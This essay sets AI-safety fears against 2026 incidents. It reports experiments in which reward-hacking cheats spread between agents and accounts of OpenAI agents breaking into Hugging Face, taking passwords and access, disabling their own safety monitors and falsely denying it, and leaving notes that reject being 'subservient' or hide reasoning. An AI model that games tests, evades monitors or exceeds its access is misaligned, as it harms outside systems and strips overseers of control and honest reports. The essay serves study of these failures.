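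In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents influence one another in 17 controlled experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, using 20,111 agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test. Honest agents could submit code that failed or stop and report the fault, while cheating agents usually wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer.

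In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. The rows below come from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates at all | 7% |
| An empty team record | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
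| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence told agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who read it while working alone, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who worked in teams without it.

Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label acts as permission to cheat, and that the record also shows agents how to do it. Knowing the method must matter a good deal, because a third of agents cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the cheat. Timing also mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted.

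Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, and showed every agent the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker than the ones with labels, because Vaid controlled only the first cheater in each network. If a problem made cheating especially tempting, agents working on it would cheat more and also have more cheating neighbours.

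The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and 14 of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Contagion also does not affect every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Someone who pictured the danger as one dominant machine would have had little reason to run these experiments. Vaid took the idea from social psychology, which has found that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Vaid also notes that most earlier research on cheating tested one model at a time. Science fiction may not be the reason, since testing one model also takes fewer resources.

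### Goals that changed along the way

A paperclip maximizer keeps its goal whatever anyone tells it, but the July agents often drifted from the task OpenAI had given them. One noted that it had "diverged" from its original challenge into work for the swarm. Another stopped because it recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and carried on.

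Vaid's agents were changeable too. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the increase therefore came from what the agent had recently read, and wiping the conversation removed it, which would not have worked on the humanoids.

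The theory behind the maximizer was better at predicting the intermediate goals agents would pursue. Some of the July agents collected passwords and access that would be useful for almost any task, as instrumental convergence suggests. They were also very reluctant to stop. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. Bostrom's machine similarly keeps working after it has reached its goal, by recounting its paperclips.

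The cause was an ordinary training problem rather than a strange final goal. OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and evaluation code during an earlier training run, and that the training had reinforced this. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, blames scoring programs that reward cheating because they fail to detect it. Researchers had known about this problem for a decade from simple experiments and did not need fiction to alert them to it. In one experiment, a game-playing agent repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

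One incident sounds like fiction. While training a version of its Astra model, OpenAI found 27 cases in which the model left notes telling itself to feel no obligation to be "subservient". The notes resemble prompts that people share online to make chatbots ignore their rules, so the model may have been repeating a familiar kind of text. Even so, a later agent could read the notes and act on them.

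### How sudden was it?

The July break-in took about two months to develop. On 12 May an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. Agents reached the internet on 26 May and gained control of the software store a month later. By 4 July they were using it so heavily that it stopped working. Staff rebuilt it, which erased the message board, although those leading the response did not know the board existed. Agents had a new board by 8 July and were running code on Hugging Face's machines on 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July.

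Earlier break-ins also made later ones easier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different model found security material left from earlier agent activity and used it to give itself administrator privileges.

A team that expects a sudden rise may prepare for one dramatic moment and pay too little attention to an odd note in a software store. But the stories are right that the last stage can be too quick for people to follow. Only three days passed between the new message board and the intrusion. The timeline also covers just one break-in, while most stories of a sudden rise are about the growth of AI's abilities. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed is better evidence about that growth.

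### Agents that wrote down their reasons

OpenAI's agents reasoned in English that staff could read. The model with the stranger's cryptocurrency considered whether it had permission, reasoned that anyone could steal the funds, and concluded, "We can deploy!" It later considered again whether this was ethical and decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model that took the hospital data considered several times whether it was acting ethically.

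OpenAI had systems for monitoring such reasoning, but they did not cover the July tests. The company later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Anyone who assumed that an AI's motives must be unreadable would have had no reason to build these monitors, which would probably have been the most effective safeguard.

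An agent's readable reasoning did not always explain its behaviour. In October OpenAI reported that two agents had weakened their own monitoring during coding work. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards. One treated an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off security alerts. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match the version it was copying, then told the user it had not done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

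OpenAI suggested that the agents' behavior might be "benign" over-persistence. But The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. The disabled alerts are consistent with both an AI hiding from its overseers and an enchanted broom taking an order too literally. The false denial is harder to explain as literal obedience, although the agent could have lost track of what it had removed.

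The advantage of readable reasoning may not last. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to omit or hide their reasoning. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers used a monitor's verdict as part of the training reward, and the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. OpenAI has also caught a model leaving notes that advised its future self to "be transparent only if asked". If models' motives do become unreadable, the cause may be training that rewards concealment, which developers can avoid, rather than a mind too advanced for anyone to follow.

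### What people did

The assumption that humans are bystanders was the least useful of the five, because people's decisions affected every stage of the July incident. OpenAI gave agents tasks that might have no solution and no good way to give up, and it left out the protections that its customers get. In later tests, running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. One team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people leading the response to the July outage still didn't know about the board.

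The repairs also involve people. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have stopped the intrusion. *AI 2027* comes closer than most stories to depicting this kind of situation, since its committee has to decide what to do about an incomplete warning.

Independent researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. But when OpenAI asked two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, it limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes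 technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The events of May and June, when there was most time to intervene, are therefore known mainly from OpenAI's own account.

### The dispute over the field's origins

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the field has focused on the wrong dangers since it began, because of the people who started it. They trace the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first three were the movements behind the mailing lists of the 1990s. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

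Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but nobody can properly test an undefined one such as "AGI" for safety. This is a good objection to promises of a "safe AGI". It has less force against work on the existing systems in OpenAI's reports, which researchers can test on particular tasks.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community sustains itself, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It describes a hypothetical computer science student who reads *Superintelligence*, joins a forum, takes a job at an AI company, and then finds that the same community is influencing journalists and governments. The paper argues that the community's moral convictions and claims to knowledge have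 fused, so outsiders need to understand its culture to judge its claims. Shazeda Ahmed has also given a talk called *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*.

Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* influenced both the lists and Orion's Arm, makes a related complaint. He thinks the field has mistaken a possibility for an inevitability by assuming that any sufficiently capable AI will have its own drives, as an animal does. Animals descend from ancestors that had to survive to reproduce, and AI systems do not. The July incident partly supports this complaint, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to preserve themselves. But they still went after passwords and access, so an AI can behave in some of the ways people feared without having an animal's history.

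In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything about the people it covers. Defenders of the field add that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. The worry about machines dominating people also did not come only from the movements in the acronym. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a warning about the "dominance of the machine" that the mathematician Norbert Wiener published in 1960, decades before the Extropians list.

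The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, says that models which get around their restrictions to finish a task show an early form of instrumental convergence, and calls this "the most classic alignment failure of all". The incidents and the blackmail test do support some of the early warnings, particularly that an AI may treat a safeguard as an obstacle, but they give much less support to the picture of a single mind with a fixed purpose.

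The reply about origins answers anyone who dismisses a claim because an extropian made it, but not the charge that the field asked too few questions. A community can be right about everything it studies and still miss something important, and contagion between agents may be an example. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions outside universities, researchers gave up some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. More contact with social psychologists might have led someone to run Vaid's experiments sooner.

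### Was attention diverted?

The critics also argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already does, such as discrimination. That argument requires evidence that people would otherwise have given those harms more time or money. Ahmed and colleagues show that money reached the safety community, including grants in 2022 from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. But he was committed to longtermist causes and probably would not have paid for research on biased hiring software instead.

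Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are still the best evidence against the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms, but they tested members of the public who had just read a few headlines. Those respondents did not have to choose between the two concerns, as a legislator with time for only one hearing on AI would.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* claims that promises of imminent AGI skew debates about how AI affects society. A company could plausibly use such promises to argue that present harms are worth accepting. To show that the promises have diverted attention from those harms, someone would need to find bills, budgets or investigations that changed because of them. The promises come from companies that want to build AGI, so people who warn against AGI are not necessarily responsible for any diversion.

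Concern about one kind of harm can also help expose another. OpenAI created its reporting framework after its agents took over the German wiki, which worried people because the agents seemed to be escaping control. Two of the first six reports described models inventing information, a present-day failure that can mislead anyone who asks a chatbot for a figure.
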